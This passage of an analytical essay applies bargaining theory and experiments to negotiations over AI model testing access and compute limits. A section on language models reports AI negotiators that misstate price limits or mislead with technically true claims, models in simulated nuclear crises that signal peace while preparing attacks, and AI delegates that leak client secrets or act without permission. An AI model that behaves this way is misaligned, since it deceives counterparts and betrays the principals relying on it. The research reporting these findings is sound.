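In the remaining 7/32 of pairs, both sides can tell afterwards that they missed a worthwhile deal. The buyer can infer from an ask of 0.45 that the seller's cost is 0.3, and the seller can infer from an offer of 0.417 that the buyer's value is 0.5. They would want to talk again, but if they had expected a second round, they would have had reason to overstate more in the first. This is a problem for Strudler's suggestion that experienced negotiators can learn the truth by discounting each other's padding. Negotiators in this model can decode the figures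 exactly, but only because the rules stop them from acting on what they learn.

The same game has other equilibria. Liang describes a family of them in which both sides treat a single figure as the only possible price. If that figure is 0.5, the developer asks 0.5 when its cost is lower, the government offers 0.5 when its value is higher, and each otherwise names a figure that rules out a deal. They then agree in a quarter of all pairs of cost and value, and realise three quarters of the possible gain. A customary rate of compensation for access could work like this. It would remove haggling, but would also prevent some deals that the straight-line strategies allow, such as one between a cost of 0.1 and a value of 0.4.

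### Why better procedures do not solve the problem

More rounds, a mediator or a different way of splitting the difference might seem to offer a remedy. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal under the following conditions:

- One party has a single indivisible thing, here access, and bargains with one other party over whether to hand it over and for how much compensation.
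- Each party knows its own valuation. The other party knows only a range, within which every value is possible, and the two valuations are statistically independent.
- The ranges overlap, so a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain.
- Both parties are risk neutral, and each values compensation the same whether or not access changes hands.
- Taking part is voluntary, so neither party, knowing its own valuation, expects to lose by it.
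- No outsider puts in money.

Under any procedure, two parties who both play equilibrium strategies will sometimes miss a deal in which *v* exceeds *c*, or make one in which it doesn't.

The proof begins by replacing any bargaining procedure with one in which the parties report their valuations to a mediator, who then makes the moves they would have made themselves. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original talks, so its original strategy was not an equilibrium one. Because of this result, called the revelation principle, Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to examine procedures in which both sides find it best to report honestly.

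Ausubel and colleagues give a short version of the remaining steps. Suppose that, whenever the reported value *v* exceeds the reported cost *c*, the mediator grants access, pays the developer *v* and charges the government only *c*. A developer that overstates its cost gets no more from the deals it keeps and loses some that would have paid it more than its cost, so it does best to report honestly. The same is true of the government. But each party receives the whole gain, *v* − *c*, and the deal produces that gain only once, so somebody has to supply the difference. With a cost of 0.3 and a value of 0.5, the government pays 0.3 and the developer receives 0.5, leaving a shortfall of 0.2.

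The mediator could try to cover the shortfall by charging an entry fee. Because taking part is voluntary, the fee can't exceed what the least eager kind of party expects to gain. A developer with a cost of 1 expects to gain nothing, and neither does a government with a value of 0, so the fee must be zero. Cleverer payment rules don't help either, because every procedure that gets honest reports and secures all worthwhile deals gives a party the same expected gain apart from a fixed sum, and that sum has the same limit as the fee.

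In the example with even distributions, the shortfall averages 1/6, equal to the average gain from making every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, with these distributions, no procedure has a higher expected total gain than the straight-line equilibrium of the sealed-offer game. A mediator who adds no money therefore can't raise the average above 27/32 of the possible gain. Ausubel and colleagues add that the limit holds for talks spread over time if both sides discount the future at the same rate. In such talks, gains can be lost through delay as well as through failure to agree.

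### Where the theorem does not apply

The impossibility result does not apply when everybody knows that a deal is worthwhile and the parties' valuations do not depend on each other's information. If the developer's cost is never above 0.4 and the government's value is never below 0.6, both always gain from a deal with compensation fixed at 0.5, and neither can get better terms by misstating its cost or value. A law that barred release without a government test might create this situation, since every developer would then lose more from failed talks than it could from granting access. Without such a law, talks over a short standard test probably come closer to this situation than talks over embedded evaluators, whose cost to a developer is harder to bound.

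A deal can also be efficient when each party has only a few possible valuations. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. A fixed price of 2 is then efficient, because only a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3 can gain from trading, and both accept that price. But the theorem applies again if even a small probability is spread across all the values between 1 and 4 for the seller and between 0 and 3 for the buyer.

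An outsider could pay the subsidy, but in the example it would have to average 1/6, which is as much as the deals are worth to the two parties combined. A foundation or an allied government might still pay it if access also benefited people outside the talks, as a safety test usually would.

Ausubel and colleagues' survey describes several further exceptions. Efficient trade may be possible when the two valuations are correlated. It is possible when the parties know each other's valuations and are uncertain only about how much the other side loses from delay. Shared ownership also helps. If two governments jointly owned a testing facility and one was to buy the other out, neither would know in advance whether it would be the buyer or the seller, so each one's reason to overstate the facility's value as a seller would offset its reason to understate it as a buyer. If all valuations within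 a range are equally likely, the facility can always go to the government that values it more, as long as neither holds more than 78.9 per cent.

Bargaining over a package can have a similar effect. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two parties and two assets that each party may value differently. They find that efficient trade is possible when each party owns one asset and the two are worth more together than apart, or when one party owns both and they are partial substitutes for each other. It is impossible when these combinations are reversed. Two institutes with complementary sets of tests fit the first case only loosely, because an institute that shares a test keeps a copy, whereas a party in the model gives up the asset it trades. Figueroa and Skreta also assume that the parties can pay each other.

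Agreement is also harder when one side knows more about something that affects what the deal is worth to both. A developer usually knows better than the government what an inspection would find. Ausubel and colleagues discuss a model in which the buyer's value depends on what the seller knows. Suppose that only the developer knows what access would cost it, that this cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that access is always worth 1.5 times as much to the government. Both sides then know that every deal would be worthwhile. But if the government offers 0.6, only developers with costs up to 0.6 accept. Their costs average 0.3, so access is worth 0.45 on average, less than the government paid. The government knows it would lose on average at any other positive offer too, because developers with little to hide are the most willing to accept, and access to them is worth the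 least. In this example, no procedure produces any deals unless access is worth at least twice its cost.

### Why bare assurances carry little weight

As well as making offers, a developer might tell the government what its limit is. The institute in the earlier example needs at least 3 weeks for its tests. Suppose it thinks the developer's limit is equally likely to be 4 weeks or 6, and it can make one final demand. If it demands 4 weeks, the developer accepts in either case and the institute gains 1 week over its minimum. If it demands 6, it gains 3 weeks with probability one half, or 1.5 on average. It therefore demands 6, and half the time the talks fail even though both sides would have accepted 4.

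The developer with a limit of 4 weeks could try to prevent this by stating its limit. If the institute believed such statements, it would demand only 4 weeks. But a developer with a limit of 6 would then also claim a limit of 4, to save itself 2 weeks. Since both kinds of developer would make the same claim, the institute learns nothing from it and goes on demanding 6, and the developer that told the truth loses the deal.

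James Fearon gave the best-known account of this problem in a 1995 article on why states fight wars that leave both of them worse off than a settlement would. He argued that private information alone can't explain these wars, since states could share it. But each state has an incentive to misrepresent its strength or its willingness to fight, so ordinary diplomatic talk can't resolve the uncertainty. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, note that in Fearon's model of a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in the example with the institute, private information affects what a party gets only if the talks fail. The institute's demand is a gamble, like the offer in Fearon's model.

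Cheap talk can convey some information, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that how much depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. In their standard example, an adviser knows a figure between 0 and 1, and a decision-maker wants to choose a number as close to it as possible. The adviser wants a number higher than the figure by a fixed amount, the bias. The decision-maker can't trust an exact report, because the adviser would inflate it, but may be able to trust a rough one. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser can credibly say whether the figure is above or below 0.3, but nothing more precise. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the adviser can't credibly say anything about the figure.

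An institute and a developer that both want a sound test, and disagree only slightly about how long it should take, could exchange rough information in this way. But a developer wants more compensation whatever its own costs are, so an untruthful developer would want to make any claim about its costs that a truthful one would.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons found in 1989 that talk can still matter in bargaining if it affects whether serious negotiation takes place. In their model, a buyer and a seller talk before making sealed offers. A party that sounds keen makes the talks more likely to continue, but gets worse terms if they do. A party with a lot to gain will accept worse terms to keep the talks going, while one with little to gain would rather protect its terms and risk ending the talks early. Each side can therefore learn something from how keen the other sounds. By this reasoning,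 an institute may learn more from a developer's remark that it badly wants an agreement than from its claim that 4 weeks is the limit.

Preliminary talk of this kind changes which deals happen, but it can't raise the average gain above 27/32 in the example with even distributions, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's result also covers procedures that begin with conversation. A party generally needs a costly signal to be believed about the limit itself. This is an act that a party with laxer terms would lose too much by imitating.

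### Results that hold for any procedure

Diplomacy has no fixed rules about who makes proposals, in what order, or when a party may leave. Fey and Ramsay therefore used the revelation principle to find results that do not depend on such details. In their model, two states dispute something of size 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, state *i* wins everything with probability *p* and loses *c* whether or not it wins. Either state can reject a settlement even after seeing its terms, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite only required that a party expect to gain when it enters the talks. Because war always involves these losses, the states always know that some division would be better for both of them than fighting.

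When each state's chance of winning is public and only its costs of fighting are private, an arbitrator can always avoid war by proposing a split that matches those chances. If the first state has a 60 per cent chance of winning, both states will accept a 60–40 split whatever their costs. But a state with low costs then gets no more than one with high costs. Fey and Ramsay prove that this is true of every procedure that always avoids war. If the terms depended on a state's costs, a state with high costs would pretend to have low ones to get better terms. States with low costs can do better than others only under procedures that carry some risk of war.

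By the same logic, if a government can improve its expected terms by seeming readier to walk away, some talks must fail.

Private information about strength is a more serious obstacle. Suppose that one state, at its strongest, would expect to win a war 70 per cent of the time and the other, at its strongest, 60 per cent, each averaging over how strong its opponent might be. A settlement has to satisfy both states even at their strongest, and weaker states will demand the same terms. These expectations add up to 130 per cent of the prize, so peace is certain only if the combined costs of war are at least 30 per cent of the prize. Fey and Ramsay show that if the costs are lower, every procedure carries some risk of war unless a third party makes up the difference. If the combined costs were 20 per cent, the third party would have to add at least 10 per cent.

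This limits the exception for deals that everybody knows to be worthwhile. In the access example, with costs up to 0.4 and values from 0.6, a single figure between the two suited every possible pair. Here, every possible pair of states has some division that both prefer to war, but there may be no single division that would satisfy both states if each were as strong as it could be.

Even so, the choice of procedure can matter when the costs of war are high enough. Fey and Ramsay discuss a model in which only one state knows the first state's chance of winning, and the uninformed state makes a single final offer. If that chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80 per cent, some procedure avoids war whenever the states' combined costs of war are at least 0.2. A single final offer is certain to avoid war only if those costs are at least 0.4. If they are 0.3, a single final offer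 risks a war that another procedure would avoid.

Two governments negotiating a compute limit are partly like the states in Fey and Ramsay's model. The political damage each would suffer from a failed summit resembles a cost of war. How well each government's developers would do in an unrestricted race resembles strength, because one side's success would affect the other's. Fey and Ramsay's results suggest that secrecy about how developers would do in a race would do more to prevent agreement than secrecy about political damage. The comparison is imperfect because an AI race might harm or benefit both governments, while the states in the model compete for a prize of fixed size. It fits access talks even less well, because a tester and a developer that fail to agree do not then fight over anything.

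### When the terms are not prices

Myerson and Satterthwaite's argument can apply to AI talks even if those talks are seldom about a price. It assumes that the thing on offer is indivisible, as when a developer either lets testers read its internal messages or doesn't. It also needs some other term that can vary, so that one side can get more at the expense of the other, but this term need not be money, since a government may have no lawful way to pay for access.

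The length of a test can take the place of money. Suppose the institute's minimum and the developer's maximum can each lie anywhere from 0 to 10 weeks, and each week matters equally to both sides. The indivisible thing is now the agreement itself. With sealed proposals, an institute that needs 3 weeks asks for 4.5, a developer that would accept 5 offers 4.17, and they fail to agree. These figures are ten times those in the failed deal over compensation. Overstating helps each side for the same reason, and the same share of deals is lost. Fey and Ramsay's model also has no separate payment, since the states divide the disputed thing itself.

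The assumption that each week matters equally is doubtful. The third week may let a tester finish an essential experiment, while the ninth adds little. If value isn't proportional to the number of weeks, the exact fractions no longer hold, and the impossibility result may not hold either. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what the good is worth to them. According to a draft of the paper, efficiency can require leaving the outcome to chance when the two valuations are nearly equal. A safety institute and a developer seem unlikely to draw lots for a model inspection, so this way around the result is probably of little practical use to them.

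Negotiators have no motive to overstate when none of the terms can vary. A tester that can only accept or reject one fixed contract gains nothing by refusing terms it would really accept, and it loses the deal. Deals can still fail for lack of compensation. A developer that would lose 0.3 by granting access worth 0.7 to the government will refuse if it gets nothing in return, but its refusal is sincere. A party's claim that it can't accept an offer is therefore more credible when the offer is fixed than when terms are still open.

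Few AI talks are that rigid. Besides the seemingly yes-or-no question of the right to publish without a veto, Anthropic and METR had to settle redaction categories and restrictions on what METR's staff could see. Either side could have held out on the veto to get better terms on those other points. A party that expects a side payment for its consent can hold out in the same way. If refusing might bring a better offer, a party has a reason to reject a first offer it would otherwise have signed.

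## What experiments and field data show about overstated minimums

Theory predicts that two self-interested negotiators will both overstate their minimums and lose some worthwhile deals as a result. Testing this requires knowing each party's true minimum, which outsiders almost never know in real talks. Experimenters therefore assign the minimums themselves. For example, they tell a student that an imaginary good costs her 30 to supply, pay her whatever she earns above that, and compare her asking price with 30.

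### Sealed offers

Many of these studies use Chatterjee and Samuelson's game of sealed offers. Radner and Schotter ran eight experiments with it in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989). Their subjects captured a large part of the possible gains, and their offers broadly followed the equilibrium's straight-line strategies. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two further experiments in which each person bargained for 50 rounds. Individual buyers and sellers again came close to the equilibrium.

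*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) uses a version of the game in which the seller's cost lies anywhere from 0 to 100 and the buyer's value anywhere from 0 to 200. In equilibrium, every seller asks for at least 17 more than her cost, and about 67.5 per cent of buyers' bids are more than 5 below the buyer's value. In a control group that played the ordinary game, 81.2 per cent of asks were more than 5 above cost, and 67.9 per cent of bids were more than 5 below value. The group made deals in 54.4 per cent of rounds, compared with half in equilibrium and three quarters if everybody were honest.

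So buyers overstated about as often as the theory predicts, and sellers somewhat less often. The group made more deals than the equilibrium implies but realised slightly less of the possible gain, 86 per cent rather than 89 per cent. Presumably some players overstated too much and lost valuable deals, while others overstated too little.

Because a sealed ask is only a demand, these results show how much people ask for, which affects whether deals fail, but not how readily they would lie about their limits.

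### Overstating when honesty pays more

Parco and Murphy mainly studied what happens when overstating stops being profitable. They used the subsidised payment rule from the Myerson–Satterthwaite argument and paid the subsidy themselves, so a player's own offer decided only whether a deal happened. A seller with a cost of 20 who faces an offer of 60 earns 40 whether she asks for 20 or 59, but nothing if she asks for 61.

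An earlier experiment by Parco and Amnon Rapoport found that people kept overstating under this rule. They may not have understood it, since the instructions described the subsidy as a separate bonus and left players to work out the combined effect. Parco and Murphy therefore gave 40 students simpler instructions, which pointed out that a player's own offer did not affect what that player earned from a deal. Each student made 50 offers to anonymous partners who changed at random.

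Even so, 40.5 per cent of asks and 44.9 per cent of bids were off by more than 5 in the player's favour. Only 22.2 per cent of asks and 30.9 per cent of bids were exactly honest. The students reached 88.8 per cent of the worthwhile deals, compared with 79.5 per cent under the old instructions, so confusion explains only part of the earlier result.

Some of the buyers' shading was more sensible than it looks. A buyer with a value of 180 could bid 100 and still meet any honest ask, because no seller's cost was above 100. The low bid risked little and reduced what the seller earned, and three buyers shaded only in this range. A seller who overstated always risked losing a deal, so the sellers' figure is better evidence that people carry over a habit from ordinary haggling.

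Sellers overstated their costs less with practice. Parco and Murphy's linear fit puts the ask of a seller with a cost of 20 at about 43 in the first 25 rounds and about 35 in the last 25. By the end of 2026, the parties to talks over embedded evaluators had been through only a handful of rounds. If a foundation subsidised access agreements so that honesty was more profitable, some negotiators would probably keep padding their figures for a while and lose deals as a result.

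### What talking changes

The players in those experiments couldn't speak to each other. When players can talk before making sealed offers, they do better than the theoretical limit. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, found that talking raised the gains above the equilibrium level, especially when the players met face to face. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining*, compared face-to-face conversation, written messages and silence, and also found that communication helped people beat the theoretical prediction.

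Players managed this by agreeing on a single price that reflected both sides' valuations, which Valley and colleagues call a "dyadic" strategy. The developer with a cost of 0.3 and the government with a value of 0.5 failed to agree under sealed offers, but if they talk first and settle on 0.4, both can submit 0.4. Neither gains by changing its offer at the last moment, because a developer that asks for more or a government that offers less loses the deal. Any profitable lie has to come earlier, when they discuss what access costs and what it is worth.

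People evidently lie about their minimums less than would serve their own interests. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit covers procedures that include conversation, so a group can beat it only if some members are more candid or more trusting than would maximize their own earnings. This is the most encouraging laboratory evidence for AI talks, since real negotiators do talk to each other. It also partly supports Strudler's idea that the two sides can discover the truth, though through candour rather than by decoding each other's bluffs.

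### Hiding priorities instead of limits

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), studied how a negotiator can exploit an honest counterpart by lying about which issues matter to her while appearing to be fair. Suppose a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values each piece of fruit at $5, while she values apples at $10 each and oranges at nothing. If both are honest, an equal division gives her two apples and him the rest, so each gets a share they value at $20. If she pretends to like all the fruit equally, she can propose to take the apples and leave him the oranges. He thinks they are getting $15 each, but she gets $30.

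The paper calls this the fixed-pie lie because the liar feigns the same priorities as the other side, which makes the amount to be shared look fixed. In its experiment, 75 people recruited online read a dialogue with an imaginary opponent and then decided whether to accept her offer, which was the same for everybody. When the opponent had lied about her priorities, 88 per cent accepted. When she had stated them honestly, only 58 per cent did, since they could see that she was keeping most of the gain. When she had asked questions but revealed nothing, 56 per cent accepted. Participants also rated the liar's offer as fairer, at 3.73 on a five-point scale against 2.81 for the honest opponent's.

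Participants had no money at stake and could not question the opponent, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. The tactic also falls outside the definition of misrepresentation used here, because it concerns priorities rather than minimum terms. But it could work in access talks. A developer that cared a lot about redactions and little about the length of a test could complain about every extra week, then accept two extra weeks as a supposed concession in return for wider redaction rights. The developer would need to know what the tester wanted, and evaluators had published much of that in their open letter of September 2026.

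The outward test would miss this, because the developer would never accept less than a minimum it had stated. Overstated minimums block deals, but false priorities made agreement more likely in this experiment, so a high rate of signed agreements does not show that the parties were honest with one another.

### Used cars and government positions

Professional traders have more at stake and more practice than students playing for $25, who have little reason to think hard about each offer. Larsen, in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, examined about 265,000 negotiations over used cars in the American wholesale trade, where the buyer and the seller may make alternating offers after an auction. He could not observe what a car was worth to either of them, so he estimated the likely range of their valuations. His estimates imply that many negotiations failed even though the buyer valued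 the car more than the seller did.

The problem evidently persists even when negotiators are experienced and real money is at stake. But Larsen's method measures lost deals, not overstatement, and a negotiation over a car might also fail because of impatience, a mistake, or the prospect of another buyer next week. Car dealers can also turn to the next auction, whereas a government institute that wants to see an unreleased model can get it only from its developer.

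Evidence about states is harder to interpret. Researchers on a large project on decision-making in the European Union asked officials and diplomats to place each government's position on a scale from 0 to 100 for every disputed issue. These scores record what governments were asking for, but a high demand does not prove that a government's stated minimum is false. Stefanie Bailer and Florian Weiler have tried to explain countries' positions in climate negotiations by economic, structural, domestic and strategic factors. A country that demands more than its emissions and income would predict may be exaggerating for strategic reasons, or it may have a powerful industry or a nervous coalition partner that the statistics miss.

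Only a government's internal instructions would show whether it overstated its minimum terms, and governments seldom release these while the talks still matter. Position data therefore cannot show how often states overstate their minimums, or whether they do so more than students in experiments.

### Language models that bargain

Language models are convenient subjects because the researcher writes their instructions and so knows their true price limits. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Negotiations lasted up to six rounds, with both sides submitting a price and a message in each round. Each model played 320 negotiations. In some, both sides knew both limits. In others, one or both sides knew only their own limit and the range within which the other's fell.

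GPT-5.2, itself one of the five models, rated how honest each side had been about its own limit. A rating of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant complete helpfulness. The ratings in the table come from negotiations in which neither side knew the other's limit, except for the last column, which comes from negotiations in which only the seller knew both limits.

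| Model | Seller's honesty | Buyer's honesty | Share of the gain won by a seller that knew both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.20 | 1.59 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 1.45 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.27 | 1.79 | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.35 | 1.66 | 42% |

Most of the behaviour behind these ratings was closer to paltering than to misrepresentation. For example, one seller with a minimum of $1.29 offered rice at $1.95 and called that a fair price. Outright lies were rare, but one Claude Opus 4.7 seller stated a minimum about a dollar above its real one. A single model assigned the ratings, so their general level is more informative than the small differences between models.

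Misleading the other side did not help. In theory, a party that knows both limits should take most of the gain, but in this experiment it took less than half. The side that knew less opened with an ambitious price, and the better-informed side made concessions. Between 97.5 and 100 per cent of the negotiations ended in a deal. This high rate is unsurprising because the researchers set every buyer's limit above every seller's and told both sides the ranges, so the models could always tell that a deal was worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply in this situation.

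When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a seller, prices moved in its favour by 35 to 47 per cent of the available gain, and its honesty rating fell by as much as 0.72. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. When they trained one model in both roles against itself, it made fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14 per cent of what was available. The wording of the messages barely changed, and the harm came from more extreme price offers, which a check for false statements would not have caught.

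A second study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), simulated 21 nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model announced an intention and separately chose an action. Models never chose to accommodate their rivals or withdraw, and they sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. These false signals resemble promises made in bad faith more than overstated minimums. Asking for a public signal and a private action on every turn also made a mismatch an obvious option.

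### Negotiators who act for somebody else

Students in laboratory experiments know their limit exactly, keep what they earn and answer to nobody. A negotiator for a government or a company often has none of these advantages. The institute's director may not know whether 3 weeks would be enough. A diplomat with written instructions can't freely trade one disclosure for another, especially when a colleague from a different ministry is sitting beside her. If her government has given her a false minimum, she can't reveal the real one because she doesn't know it.

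For these reasons, conversation probably helps official delegations less than it helped pairs of students. It may help technical staff more, because they understand what a test requires and gain little personally from an extra week. The Hugging Face inquiry, in which OpenAI filled gaps that its visitors had pointed out, resembled the face-to-face experiments more than a ministers' summit does.

Delegation also creates the risk that a negotiator will represent her own side badly. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested this risk in AI systems with a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. It gives a model a client, a limit, some facts to keep secret, and a range of offers that it may accept only after asking the client. The model then negotiates over a refund, a medical bill or a similar matter against a scripted opponent. Liu ran 17 open-weight models, mostly small or medium-sized,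 through 1,435 scenarios each.

In 48 per cent of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, the model had breached at least one duty to its client by accepting terms below the limit, acting without permission or giving away a secret. The rate ranged from 18 per cent for Gemma-4-26B-A4B to 96 per cent for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The client could not have told from the signed deal alone whether a breach had occurred. When the client tightened the limit partway through, 13 per cent of the later agreements met only the old limit, which is worrying for negotiators whose instructions from home change during talks.

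The most common failure in many models was telling the opponent their client's true limit rather than overstating it. Disclosure rates ranged from 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu tested how much this can hurt the client using a simple rule-based program. The program secured 70 per cent of the available gain on average, but nothing once he added one sentence disclosing its limit, because the scripted opponent then offered exactly that amount and held to it. Liu made this opponent harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. He did not test the leading commercial models or score false claims made to the opponent, so his results don't show how often AI delegates bluff.

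If such leaks are common, an AI delegate's stated limit might be more credible than a human negotiator's. But a client who expected leaks could put a false limit in the instructions, which the model would then disclose as the real one.

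## Talks among many parties: vetoes, side payments and brokers

Bargaining experiments mostly study two parties, but many governments may each hold a veto over a shared testing programme or a compute limit. Suppose each government overstates the minimum it would accept, and the chance that a deal can meet that stated minimum is 90 per cent, independently of the others. With two governments, the chance that a deal can satisfy both is 81 per cent. With ten, the chance of satisfying all of them is 35 per cent, and with 27, the number of states in the European Union, it is only 6 per cent. For 27 governments to have an 81 per cent chance, each would have to reduce its overstatement until its own chance was above 99 per cent.

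The figures understate the chance of a deal if the governments' demands tend to succeed or fail together. If all 27 exaggerate the same worry about trade secrets, one clause on secrecy might satisfy them all, and the chance of a deal could be as high as 90 per cent. But the calculation also assumes that a government exaggerates no more in a large group than in a small one, and there are good reasons to expect it to exaggerate more.

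### Why larger groups get less honesty

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision on which everybody must agree. They proved that, as the number of parties grows, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project goes to zero. Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, lists the conditions behind this result and a similar one by Rafael Rob:

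- Each party's value for the project is private information and independent of the others' values.
- Nobody has to contribute, so each party must expect to gain from taking part.
- The contributions cover the cost, with no money from outside.
- The group cannot keep anybody from enjoying the benefits.

Suppose a testing programme costs 0.4 per member government, and each government's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The programme goes ahead if the governments' stated values add up to at least the total cost, and each government pays in proportion to its stated value. A government that understates its value is in effect overstating its minimum terms, because it claims it would refuse to make a contribution that it would actually accept.

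If a government with a true value of 0.6 has one honest partner, claiming a value of zero cuts the programme's chance of going ahead from 80 per cent to 20. The government's expected gain falls from 0.15 to 0.12, so this extreme lie leaves it worse off, although a milder one would leave it better off. With 26 honest partners, the same claim cuts the chance only from 97 per cent to 93, and the government saves its whole contribution. Its expected gain rises from 0.12 to 0.56. Every other government has a similar temptation, and if they all give in, nobody pays for the programme.

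A different payment rule would not solve the problem. In a large group, one government's report has almost no effect on whether the programme goes ahead, so each government will send whichever report gives it the smallest bill. Governments will therefore report honestly only if their bills are nearly equal. But a government that values the programme at almost nothing can veto any bill above that value, so all the bills must be close to zero.

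Myerson and Satterthwaite's two-party method gives the exact limit in this example. When the programme goes ahead, the group can collect on average no more than 2*v* − 1 from a government with value *v*, so it can cover a cost of 0.4 per member only if the governments' values average at least 0.7 across the cases in which it goes ahead. Two governments can reach that average by going ahead only when their values add up to at least 1.1. Among 27 governments, the average value is nearly always close to 0.5, so the programme can very rarely go ahead.

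| Governments | Chance that the programme is worth its cost | Highest chance of its going ahead under any procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 41% |
| 10 | 86% | 3% |
| 27 | 96% | Less than 0.1% |

The result depends on the cost growing with the number of governments. If the programme costs 0.8 in total however many governments join, the best procedure funds it 41 per cent of the time with two governments, 74 per cent with ten and 85 per cent with 27. A single set of automated tests that every institute can run is closer to this fixed-cost case. A programme is closer to the case in the table if each new member adds another language, another set of experts and more computing to pay for.

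A compute limit fits the pessimistic result better. Each government contributes by giving up computation, so the total sacrifice grows with the number of members, and a slower race would also benefit countries that gave up nothing. The limit would also leave some governments worse off unless the others compensated them. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, analyse changes of this kind. Those who gain understate their gains to pay less, and those who lose exaggerate their losses to receive more. They have reason to be honest only because a lie might sink the project, and that reason weakens as each party's influence shrinks. As that influence approaches zero, the group either keeps the status quo or forces the change on somebody.

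Landowners above the same oil field usually do better if they run it as one unit than if each pumps as fast as possible. People broadly agreed that joint management was efficient, yet Lehrer and Neeman cite research showing that in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, as many as 60 per cent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were not fully under joint management. Case studies of similar reforms found that having more parties, and more uncertainty about their costs and benefits, slowed agreement.

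Governments' valuations of a compute limit are probably not independent, because they all depend partly on how dangerous AI turns out to be. In some economic models, even slight correlation lets an organiser get truthful reports by making each party's payment depend on what the others report. Lehrer and Neeman object that the organiser would have to know how each party's preferences relate to its beliefs about every other party. Their theorem allows for correlation between close neighbours, but not for a common danger of unknown size. The theory is therefore less conclusive for compute limits than for an ordinary public project. The number of governments that matter may also be small, since few countries have the chips or the developers to break a limit.

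In a market, adding participants has the opposite effect. Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams showed in 1994 that, in a simple auction with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the size of misstatements falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of traders. A seller who asks too much loses her sale to a rival and has little chance of moving the price. A government with a veto has no such rival, because the group can't replace its consent with somebody else's.

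The veto hinders efficient agreement more than the number of parties alone does. Dearden cites a result by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont that very large groups can make efficient decisions and balance their budget if nobody has the right to refuse. Sovereign states have that right and would be reluctant to give it up in talks about AI.

### Majorities and clubs

Majority rule removes any single party's veto, but someone still has to pay. Dearden writes that Mailath and Postlewaite's result implies that a very large group under majority rule must take an extreme amount from the minority. In the example where the lowest possible value is zero, the minority would have to cover the whole cost. A government that expected this would probably not join.

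Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, is more hopeful and argues that every country may be better off if a majority can decide. A country that loses one vote may still gain overall because many other projects no longer stall. The best voting rule depends on how different the countries are, how much the majority can tax the minority, and whether side payments are available. Members would also need to adopt the rule before they knew which of them it would hurt. In a one-off negotiation over a compute limit, a government that knows it will lose the vote can stay away.

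Bond and Eraslan (2007), in *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, showed that unanimity, which gives every voter a veto, makes voters better off in many circumstances when the proposer can tailor the proposal to the voting rule. For example, a sponsor who needs every government's consent to a testing standard has to write one that reluctant governments can accept. Earlier research had concluded that unanimity destroys information and so makes voters worse off, but Bond and Eraslan showed that this conclusion depends on holding the proposal fixed.

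The voting rule can also change how much the parties learn from one another's claims. *Rhetoric in legislative bargaining with asymmetric information* (Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models a chair and two legislators who decide on a policy and on how to divide some benefits. Everybody knows which policy each legislator prefers, but only the legislator himself knows how much he cares about it. Each legislator sends the chair a message, with no direct penalty for misrepresenting how much he cares. The chair then makes a proposal, which passes if at least one legislator votes for it.

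In the equilibria that Chen and Eraslan consider, at most one legislator's message informs the chair, and it can convey only whether he will "fight" or "compromise". If he says "fight", she proposes a minimal change of policy and gives him nothing. If he says "compromise", she offers him benefits in exchange for a larger change. He can't credibly say how large a benefit he would need, however close his views are to hers. So a delegate's announcement that her government might compromise can be informative even when the exact benefit she says it needs is not.

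In a model with three players, a chair can be worse off facing two legislators under majority rule than facing one who has a veto. When legislators compete for her offer, each has less reason to say "fight" even when he means it, so she learns less about what he would accept. Similarly, if the sponsor of an AI testing standard could choose between two partners, both might sound more flexible than they were. With only three players, the model is weak evidence of what 27 delegations could convey.

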